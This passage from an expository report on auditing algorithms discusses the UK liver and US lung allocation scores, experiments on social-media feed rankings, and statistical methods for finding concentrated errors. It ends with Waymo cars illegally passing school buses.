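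### Evidence in the scheme's defence

The scheme's developers have evidence that it saves lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how they compared three ways of ranking patients before the launch: by M1 alone, M2 alone, and the difference between them. They simulated all three on patients whose records they had not used to build the models, and chose the difference as the best option. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly compared with the period before. Patients also survived significantly longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

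These results do not show which part of the scheme helped, because the score was introduced at the same time as allocation moved from regional to national. National allocation gave very ill patients in poorly served regions access to more livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from this change, a better measure of need, or both. To separate the effects, an auditor could simulate national allocation with the old severity score.

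The benefit also looks less steady over a longer period. Of the patients who joined the list in the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. The ninety-month review reports 6 to 12 per cent for the yearly groups since the launch, which include patients who joined during the pandemic.

Younger patients can be worse off even if fewer patients die overall. After the scheme launched, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates became more equal across age groups. That counts in the scheme's favour if older patients were previously more likely to die waiting. But a count of deaths leaves out the decades of life a younger patient may lose and the years spent too ill to work or start a family.

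### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant then reviewed the whole scheme. According to the charity British Liver Trust, the review would decide whether to keep or change the scheme, and NHS Blood and Transplant's senior managers would receive the recommendations. In April 2025, seven patient organisations published a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They acknowledged that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but asked the reviewers to reconsider the weighting of age and, now that more data existed, to consider years of life beyond the five-year cap. They also asked whether the 2022 update had helped cancer patients as intended.

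Judging by *NLOS*, PSC Support's September 2025 response to the reviewers' draft recommendations, the draft would change the objective itself. The reviewers proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD. Age would no longer be an unadjusted input. Patients could appeal, and those involved would have a tool to calculate scores. PSC Support welcomed the proposals but was deeply concerned that changes agreed earlier had not been implemented after more than five years.

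A score based on need would remove the horizon flaw, because it would not calculate benefit over five years. It would also abandon the aim of giving each liver to the patient who would gain most from it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest three other ways to reduce the age bias: collecting better data, adding a rule about the age distribution of recipients, or removing age as an input. They like the last option least, because removing a sensitive input is usually ineffective and can make matters worse. Removing age from the liver score would leave the five-year cap in place, and other inputs that vary with age could still lower younger patients' scores.

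The review committee had finished its work by December 2025, more than ten years after the charity's warning. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation, but gave no date for a new score.

### The US lung score

On 9 March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which manages organ allocation in the United States, replaced its system for allocating lungs. The old system offered lungs to one category of patients after another. The new one gives each patient a score out of 100 that combines medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant, biological factors that make a match harder, access for groups such as children, and how practical it is to get the lungs to the patient. Urgency and expected survival together account for up to 50 points.

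Blood type is one of the biological factors. Patients with type O blood can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, while those with type AB can accept lungs from donors of any blood type. The designers therefore gave type O patients the most points for blood type, but they got less than half a point out of 100.

They had relied on a simulation that wrongly let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Type O patients could therefore receive incompatible lungs in the simulation, and it predicted that their transplant rate would rise under the new system.

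A population simulation gave false reassurance because it didn't require donors and recipients to have compatible blood types, a rule so basic that nobody thought to check for it. A table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type would have revealed the problem immediately, because it would have shown type O patients receiving organs from type A donors. Running the old allocation rules through the same simulator would probably have revealed it too, because type O patients would have received more transplants in the simulation than they had in reality.

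Routine monitoring uncovered the error after three months. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 276 type O patients received transplants in that time, down from 308 in the three months before the change. Transplants for every other blood type had increased. When staff investigated why the results did not match the prediction, they found the fault in the simulation.

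Other figures were consistent with this. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) explains that more type O lungs were going to patients of other blood types. Type O patients were waiting longer and were more urgently ill by the time they received a transplant.

OPTN held a two-week public consultation on the correction. Its board approved new points on 22 September 2023, and they took effect on 27 September, less than seven months after the launch.

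| Points for blood type | Type O | Type B | Type A | Type AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2023 | 0.455 | 0.244 | 0.046 | 0 |
| From 27 September 2023 | 5 | 2.238 | 0.303 | 0 |

In an invented example, a type O lung becomes available for two candidates. One has type A blood and 30 points for everything except blood type, and the other has type O blood and 28. The type A patient wins by 30.05 to 28.46 under the old points, but the type O patient wins by 33.00 to 30.30 under the new ones. The change raised the type O patient's advantage for blood type from 0.41 points, which was enough to settle near-ties, to 4.70.

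OPTN found its problem much sooner than the UK found the one in its liver scheme, partly because OPTN had predicted that type O patients would receive more transplants. When their transplants fell in the first three months, that was clearly a warning. An auditor should ask an operator to write down its predictions for each important group before a launch, and the date it will check them.

### What the new points changed

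Lyden and colleagues compared about 2,800 adults who were on the list in the six and a half months before the correction with about 2,760 who were on it in the six and a half months after it. Some patients were in both groups. The researchers adjusted for urgency, expected survival, height, immune sensitivity and transplant centre. Before the correction, type O patients received transplants at 40 per cent of the rate for type A patients. Afterwards, they received them at 52 per cent of that earlier type A rate, an increase of 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47 per cent). The rates for other blood types did not change significantly.

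The study was not a randomised trial, and the supply of donors changed over time, with more type O lungs available from February 2024. But the results were very similar when the researchers looked only at the first four months of each period, which excluded most of that increase.

The new points mainly changed who received lungs, so the argument for them is fairness between blood types rather than fewer deaths overall. Lyden and colleagues estimated what would have happened if OPTN had used them from the start with the same total number of transplants. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, type A patients about 49 fewer and type B patients about 10 fewer. Total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O patients and 4.8 more among patients with types A and B.

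Type O patients still have the lowest transplant rate. Urgency and expected survival can outweigh blood type in the score, so equal rates were never likely, and OPTN has to decide how much inequality is acceptable. The formula itself may also disadvantage type O patients more than these figures show, because doctors can ask a review board to raise a patient's score and did so disproportionately for type O patients, especially before the correction. When staff can make such exceptions, an auditor should analyse the calculated scores as well as the final ones.

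The new points also narrowed the gap between taller and shorter patients, which nobody had intended. Before the correction, patients 175 centimetres tall received transplants at a 65 per cent higher rate than patients 160 centimetres tall. Afterwards, the difference was 42 per cent, although the points for height had not changed. As with Instagram's jointly tuned weights, changing one component altered the effect of another.

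## Measuring the effects of a live recommender

An auditor can test an organ-allocation score by running it on old waiting lists, but a feed changes the people who use it. Someone who sees more quarrels may join in, follow the people who started them, or stop opening the app. The ranking model learns from these reactions, and authors notice which posts do well and write more like them. Even an auditor who knows every weight in the formula can't calculate what the feed does to people, because the result depends on how they respond.

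Records of past use can't show a recommender's effect on its users either. If people who see angry posts are angrier than others, the feed may have made them angry, or they may already have been following angry accounts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of YouTube, whose recommendations many people blamed for leading viewers to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

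An experiment can separate the effects of a feed from differences that already existed between its users. If researchers assign people at random to two versions of the feed, the groups differ at the start only by chance. Any later difference too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions.

### Four designs and what they can prove

| Design | What it can prove | What it misses |
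|---|---|---|
| The operator's randomised tests and long-term holdouts | How a version of the system affects anything the operator measures | Changes that reach both groups, such as new habits among authors |
| Re-ranking through a browser extension | How a different order or selection of posts affects volunteers' behaviour and attitudes | Phone apps, and most of the posts the platform could have chosen |
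| Data donated by volunteers | What the system promotes, and to whom | Whether the ranking changed anyone |
| Automated test accounts | Whether a difference between accounts changes what they receive | Any effect on people |

The operator's own tests are the most powerful, because they cover phones as well as computers and every post the system could have shown. They can also run long enough for users to adjust to a new ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite industry experience that this takes about three months, so a two-week test may capture only first reactions.

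Even a long holdout can understate an effect. If a new ranking promotes quarrelsome posts, authors will write more of them, and people in the holdout will read them too. The comparison leaves out any harm that both groups suffer. An operator can reduce this problem by assigning whole countries or communities, rather than individuals, to each version, but then has far fewer units to compare.

An auditor who receives such results should first count the people in each group. If an operator assigned 720,000 users to two groups as if by coin toss, the group sizes would differ by more than about 1,700 only one time in 20. A gap of 5,000 suggests that some users are missing from one group's records, which can create a false effect or hide a real one.

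Outside researchers can run their own randomised tests with a browser extension. As *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains, the extension captures the posts the platform sends, changes their order and displays the result. It can also remove posts or add ones from elsewhere, such as news organisations or other volunteers' feeds. But researchers can't see the full inventory of posts the platform considered, so they can't test a ranking that chooses from all of them.

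Auditors can use donated data to see what a platform promotes without changing anything on it. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They compared how important each person considered 19 values, such as tradition or caring, with how often those values appeared in posts from followed accounts and how much the algorithm amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the values ranked in the same order, and −1 that the order was reversed. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts but −0.15 for amplification. The amplification figure was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

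Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts that offend their values, and the algorithm responds to those replies by showing them more such posts. Democrats' likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies did not. However, the researchers had only 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and few were replies. To test the loop directly, X could lower the weight its algorithm gives replies for a random group of users and see whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

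Automated accounts give researchers more control, because researchers can make two accounts identical except for one characteristic. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 week-long tests with automated accounts. Most of the accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then watched what TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more videos that suited their side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more videos that opposed theirs.

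Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if likes, views and similar measures had driven its choices. The real gap was substantially larger than the models predicted, but the researchers couldn't say whether it came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations.

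*A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025), a working paper from the German research institute WIK, reviews what auditors have achieved with different levels of access. It concludes that outsiders can sometimes do meaningful audits with restricted access, but that help from the platform makes the findings more precise and more informative about causes. For example, outsiders who count the harmful posts on a platform learn how common such posts are but not why the moderation software missed them. To find out why, they need to give the software posts with known characteristics and change one characteristic at a time. Black-box tests can also reveal a fault, but evidence that a system works correctly requires white-box access.

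### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all the tweets in random order. The most recent tweets already reflected the user's choice of whom to follow, so any difference between the two sets came from the ranking.

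The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of chronological tweets vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
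| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments showed that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to those in a chronological list, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological list. An operator that measured only time spent would have missed this.

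The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the ten or so tweets the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisanship, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed. The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per user, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform that can choose from all its tweets might do better.

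The study compared the feeds at one moment, so it can't show whether the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. X has since rewritten its ranking code, but an auditor could repeat the method on the current system within a few weeks.

### Field experiments on X's feed

Researchers have to change the feed itself to find out what a ranking does to people over time. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model identified political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For a week after a three-day baseline, one group saw about 91 per cent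 fewer of these posts than its controls. Its members then felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more of the posts felt 2.5 degrees colder than their controls.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and inferred that any effect would be small, but their figures support that inference only weakly. The repost rate was 0.74 per cent among the controls and 0.46 per cent among people who saw fewer hostile posts, more than a third lower. The study was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance or a real loss of engagement for the platform.

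Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among those who had previously used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one moved these opinions by only 0.02 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Neither switch significantly affected party allegiance or hostility between supporters of the two parties.

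The researchers' explanation is that the ranking changed whom people followed. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. If the ranked feed had already changed whom people followed, turning it off wouldn't undo that. This could explain why replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for their own results. Only 24 per cent of their participants had been using the chronological feed, and this group may have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure.

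An auditor should be careful with a holdout made up of long-standing users, because moving them back to an old ranking may have no effect even if the current ranking changed them years ago. The operator should also assign some new users to the holdout on the day they join.

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months. The first promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third added posts from 95 news sources. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, and the fifth replaced some with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.

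Together, the five rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

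The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. Ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, so the result for hostility, which met only that threshold, is not strong evidence on its own. It is more credible because all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of roughly similar size, although they measured only warmth towards the other party.

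These experiments conflict less than they seem to because they used different comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranking with a chronological feed, while the other two teams compared it with rankings they had designed to reduce hostility. An auditor could conclude that X could run a less divisive feed, but not that its ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. The extra time spent on X is also a clue to what its ranking optimises for. If the ranking already maximised time spent on X on computers, re-ranking by outsiders should not have increased that time.

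### The counterfactual audit

To enforce some rules, a regulator may only need to know whether a platform treats two cases alike. Cen and Shah's test suits these rules because it compares the feeds of two otherwise identical users. It can also compare one user's feed with and without algorithmic filtering.

The auditor collects m posts from each feed and fits the same statistical model to both sets. In the simplest case, the model has one parameter, such as the share of adverts that are for well-paid jobs. If the two estimated shares are a and b, the platform fails when

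(a − b)² / [a(1 − a)] ≥ (2/m) × 3.84

The figure 3.84 limits false alarms to about 5 per cent. Suppose that well-paid jobs make up 30 per cent of one user's adverts and 20 per cent of the other's. The left side is then 0.048. With 100 adverts per user, the right side is 0.077 and the platform passes, but with 1,000 adverts it is 0.0077 and the platform fails. The regulator should fix the number of posts in advance, because a platform can pass just because the auditor collected too few.

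The auditor needs a list of pairs to test, a statistical model, a tolerated rate of false alarms, and the ability to run the algorithm on inputs of their choice, including invented users. They don't need the code or real users' personal data. But a feed's inputs can include years of activity, which a new test account doesn't have, so the operator would probably have to provide a special interface.

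If a platform passes, nobody should be able to tell with confidence from a person's later decisions which of the two feeds that person saw. This holds for anyone, however easily influenced, because the inputs can affect their decisions only through the posts. If nobody can distinguish the feeds using the best available estimates from the posts, nobody can do so using the decisions either. The guarantee is approximate and depends on there being many posts. It also assumes that the algorithm draws each post independently, which is untrue of a feed that spaces out posts by the same author.

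Passing doesn't mean that a feed is good, since both users could receive equally harmful posts. If an auditor tests 100 pairs with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, a platform that obeys the rule would still fail about five times on average. Cen and Shah therefore let the auditor tolerate a set share of failures. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2020, they built this tolerance into the rule itself and compared the ranked feed with a "natural" one based on what the user had agreed to see, for instance by following an account.

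### How many people an experiment needs

A feed can affect millions of people slightly, and only a large experiment can detect a small effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups of equal size is

n ≈ 16σ² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ² is the variance of the outcome, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

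Suppose that 10 per cent of users say a feed makes them feel worse, and a new ranking would raise this to 10.2 per cent. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so

n ≈ 16 × 0.09 / 0.002² = 360,000

A platform with 45 million users would need only 1.6 per cent of them to fill both groups. If it launched the new ranking for everyone, 90,000 more people would feel worse. An outside study with 5,000 people in each group, slightly more in total than Stray and colleagues had, could reliably detect a rise only if the share feeling worse reached about 11.7 per cent.

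When researchers measure a difference in standard deviations, the formula becomes n ≈ 16/d². Detecting the 0.47 difference in anger that Milli and colleagues found would take about 70 people in each group, or fewer if each person rated both feeds. Detecting the 0.027 change in hostility would take about 22,000 in each group. Stray and colleagues detected it with a control group of 2,729, partly because they combined five rankings and partly because they surveyed people before and after the change. If people's earlier answers explain 80 per cent of the variance, an experiment needs a fifth as many people, or about 4,400 in each group here.

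Privacy measures can further increase the sample size an auditor needs. Harpenau and colleagues describe a way to check a platform's fairness in which the platform adds random noise to its figures to protect individuals. With typical settings, the noise means the auditor needs a sample about four times as large.

Operators can see effects that outsiders cannot. An outside study that finds no effect doesn't show that the platform has none, so it should report the smallest effect it could have detected. A regulator with a legal right to internal data should ask for the results and confidence intervals from the operator's experiments, including those on versions that never launched. If these results cover only sessions, clicks and revenue, the regulator can ask the operator to put a survey question to people in an existing holdout and a matching group on the current version, which would cost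 much less than a new experiment.

### Surveys are proxies too

The main objection to this approach is that what people say they want is also a proxy. Economists have often trusted behaviour more than words, because people's answers may not predict what they do. Harpenau and colleagues warn that survey participants misremember and give answers that make them look good. People may also ask for things that make a feed worse by other standards, as Twitter users did when they favoured tweets from their own political side.

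Despite these problems, an auditor can still use surveys. A second measure is meant to expose faults in the first, so it should go wrong in different ways, just as counts of illnesses exposed a fault in using medical costs as a measure. Someone who replies to a post in anger adds to its engagement but can still say in a survey that they don't want more like it. A difference between the two measures doesn't prove that the survey is right, but it gives the operator something to explain and can show which part of the formula to examine. In the data from Epstein and colleagues, likes and reposts agreed with people's stated values and replies did not, so an auditor would start with the weight on replies.

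Platforms have their own evidence that surveys are useful. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. Retention is itself a measure of behaviour, so these answers must contain some information that clicks don't provide.

The timing of a survey also affects the result. When Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people inside the feed about their emotions, those who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference. An auditor should survey people at both times and check whether their answers predict what they do later, such as muting an account or leaving the platform.

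A ranking can improve one survey measure and worsen another. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the ranking with added news reduced partisan hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but made people's reported experiences worse by 0.068. An operator that promises an enjoyable feed would have reason to reject that ranking, while one that promises to bring people together might accept it.

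## Finding errors in a system that is usually right

Live experiments measure average effects, and a good average can make an audit less likely to find a serious flaw. Errors are rare, so a sample contains few for the auditor to examine. Staff who see the system proved right every day also stop questioning it. Once the system is more accurate than its reviewers, their disagreement no longer shows that it is wrong.

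### What a good average hides

Suppose a system makes random errors in 2 per cent of cases and also gets 30 per cent of cases wrong in a group that makes up 1 per cent of all cases. The method it replaced was wrong in 5 per cent of cases in every group.

| | Cases | Errors, old method | Errors, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1,000 | 50 | 320 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 4,950 | 1,980 |
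| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,300 |

The new system makes fewer than half as many errors overall, and the operator could truthfully call it a great improvement. But the group's error rate has risen from 5 to 32 per cent. The auditor should compare the two methods on the same cases, group by group. The new system's figures alone would show that it often fails the group, but not that the group's error rate used to be lower.

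A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 20 ordinary errors and 3 systematic ones. The three systematic errors would all come from the ten or so group members in the sample. That is suspicious, because at an error rate of 2 per cent, ten cases would contain three or more errors only about once in 1,160 samples. But the auditor would notice the cluster only if they thought to check that group. If they searched 500 groups of this size, they would have roughly a one in three chance of finding such a cluster by luck, so a cluster in a random sample is only a reason to investigate further.

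To follow up, the auditor takes 300 new cases from the group alone. These would contain about 90 systematic errors and 6 ordinary ones, too many to attribute to chance. Finding 300 group members by random sampling would take about 30,000 cases.

### What a clean sample proves

If n random cases contain no errors, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from the same arithmetic as catching false log entries. For 1,000 cases with no errors, the upper limit is about 0.3 per cent.

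In the example, the systematic errors make up exactly 0.3 per cent of all cases (30 per cent of 1 per cent). Even an audit that found no errors in 1,000 random cases could barely rule out a fault of this size. About ten of those cases would come from the group, and ten clean cases only limit the group's error rate to 26 per cent. (The rule of three gives 30 per cent, because it is slightly too high for such small samples.)

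### When reviewers defer to the system

These calculations assume that whoever checks a case can recognise an error. Suppose the operator's reviewers are as accurate as the old method, their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, and each case needs a yes or a no. They would then disagree with the system in about 7,070 of the 100,000 cases, and the system would be right in 69 per cent of those. A reviewer who tracked who was right would learn to defer to the system, which is sensible on average. Within the group, however, the reviewer would be right in 90 per cent of disagreements, so a policy of deferring does the most harm where the system most needs correcting.

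Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Vadlamani and colleagues say that an audit should examine it, but that there are no good benchmarks for it. An auditor can still measure it in a particular workplace by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, then checking how often they change it and whether the change was right. The auditor can also plant cases with recommendations known to be wrong. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors when they work alone but only 10 per cent after seeing the recommendation, their review offers little protection.

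When a system outperforms its reviewers, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement. A biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly, and a repayment record can show whether a borrower was a good risk. A clear rule also helps, because a reviewer can see that a self-driving car broke the law even if its software drives better than they do.

### Why selection concentrates errors

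Many systems select the cases with the highest scores, which are also the cases they are most likely to have overrated. Suppose that 1,000 job applicants are equally suitable, and that a model's scoring errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 32 points too high on average, because the top applicant is the one the model overrates most. With 100 applicants, the average error in the highest score will be about 25 points. Real applicants differ in merit, but those selected still tend to be worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

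The curse affects even an unbiased model. If a model also overrates one kind of case, selection can fill up with cases of that kind. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, show that if a fraction p of candidates is badly overrated and a system picks the best of N, its chance of picking an overrated one can be as high as

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of being overrated and the system chooses the highest scorer from 100, the chance that it chooses an overrated one is about 63 per cent when overrated candidates outscore all the others. The chance is zero when overrated candidates still score too low to win. An error rate measured on random cases doesn't show which of these will happen.

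Ma and Zhao tested this on surrogate models, which predict the results of expensive experiments so that researchers need to try only the most promising designs. In one task, the designs were 576 settings for a program that classifies breast cancer data. The researchers had tried them all, so they knew how well each performed. They fitted two simple linear models by the same method. One model overrated 24.7 per cent of random designs by more than a set tolerance, and the other overrated 25.2 per cent. They then had each model repeatedly pick the design it rated highest from 1,000 drawn at random. The first model never overrated its pick by more than the tolerance, and the second always did.

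The deployment was simulated, and its small scale probably exaggerated the contrast. A draw of 1,000 from only 576 designs, with repeats allowed, includes any given design about 82 per cent of the time. Each model therefore kept choosing the same few designs, which makes results near 0 or 100 per cent likely. Another task, with 1,152 designs, gave more varied results. On that task, ten models had error rates between 28 and 33 per cent on random designs. When they picked the best of many, four failed almost every time, five failed less than 1 per cent of the time, and one failed 13 per cent.

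Ma and Zhao recommend auditing what the system selects. The auditor repeatedly draws a pool of candidates, lets the model choose one, and checks only that choice. By the rule of three, about 300 checks without a failure are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of choices fail. If the system picks one candidate from 100, checking candidates at random instead would take about 30,000 checks without a failure, because the auditor would have to show that no more than one candidate in 10,000 is overrated.

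The lesson applies to systems that select people, though the figures may not. Ma and Zhao could look up the true value of every choice, while a hospital may wait years to learn whether it chose the right patients. Most such systems also select many people at once, which weakens the effect. Auditors who check only the people a system selected cannot learn whom it should have selected.

### The outcomes of rejected cases

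A bank finds out when it lends to someone who defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Suppose it approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and 27 of those 900 default. Any number of the 100 rejected applicants might have repaid, so the bank was wrong about between 2.7 and 12.7 per cent of applicants. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. They would also misrepresent the bank's mistakes, because they would reveal every bad loan but no mistaken refusals.

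The most direct remedy is for the bank to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Suppose it lends to 300 of them over a year, and 240 repay. This gives the auditor an estimate that about 80 per cent of rejected applicants would repay, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 75 to 85 per cent. The test leaves the bank with 60 bad loans, and whether it should lend to such applicants in future depends on what a default costs. A transplant service could not run this test, since giving a liver to a low-ranked patient would take it from someone else.

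Sometimes the missing outcome exists in other records. Obermeyer and colleagues could count the illnesses of patients whom the hospital algorithm had passed over, because the hospital went on treating them. An auditor of a lender might find out how rejected applicants fared with other lenders. If staff make the final decision and receive cases at random, and some approve more than others, the auditor can use their extra approvals to learn how borderline applicants turn out.

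### Where to look

The auditor can search for concentrated errors in several ways, each with its own costs and gaps.

| Method | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by group | About 300 checked cases per group | Groups that nobody thought of or that the records don't identify |
| Cases where the old and new methods disagree | Running both methods on the same cases | Errors that both methods make |
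| Complaints and appeals | Staff time to investigate | People who never learn of the decision or don't know it was wrong |
| Later outcomes | Months or years of waiting | Outcomes that the decision itself prevented |
| Several equally accurate models | Training the models and reviewing the cases they flag | Errors that all the models share |

Disagreements between the two methods are a good place to start because they can reveal a group nobody had considered. In the invented example, if the two methods' errors are unrelated, the methods disagree in about 7 per cent of cases, and those cases contain 95 per cent of the new system's errors. The group makes up 1 per cent of all cases but nearly 5 per cent of the disagreements. An auditor who looked for over-represented kinds of case might notice the group and then sample it directly. Real methods often share mistakes, so this search usually finds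 less than the example suggests.

Complaints are an easy way to find possible errors, but their number is a poor measure of how common an error is, since people can't complain about a score they have never heard of. An auditor should treat even one plausible complaint as a reason to sample similar cases. Later outcomes are most useful when the operator has written down a forecast to compare them with, as the case of the US lung score showed.

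The last method relies on developers being able to train several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular cases. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) uses this to decide which cases an expert should review. It measures how clearly the models' combined prediction favours one answer, and how much each model's prediction changes when the case changes slightly. The expert reviews a case if the combined prediction is too close or the individual predictions change too much.

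This procedure can fail by letting an incorrect prediction through without review, which Banerjee and colleagues call an audit risk, or by sending a correct one to the expert, which they call an audit cost. In their tests on language tasks and tables of data, using several models instead of one substantially reduced the risk but moderately increased the number of reviews.

The method suits cases where the data leave the answer uncertain. It is much worse at detecting a flawed objective, because models trained on the same target share its faults. A hundred models that predict medical costs could all underrate the same patients. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree and still be wrong. They also assume that the expert is always right.

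### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to a company statement quoted by The Robot Report, its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. In September 2025, a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a media report of this one incident. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that earlier incidents were likely, since Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week.

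The incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, but its cameras had repeatedly recorded Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* explains that the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally. This gave the district a record that did not depend on Waymo or on complaints.

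In a letter to Waymo that November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo's crash record could not have revealed this error, because none of the incidents caused a collision. The company's own monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September, and by October its engineers were analysing a rise in such events. The district's records were still useful, because they showed how often the error recurred in one city and whether it stopped after Waymo's fix.

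### Was the objective at fault?

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could misclassify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on. The fix stopped the software from prioritising a clear path for the bus over the requirement to stay stopped.

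By this account, the order of the system's priorities partly caused the behaviour. But the feature had not behaved this way before the update, so a change in prediction also contributed. The filing doesn't describe the system's objective function or specify whether the priority was a weight, a learned preference or a hand-written rule. It also links only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the violations Austin had recorded.

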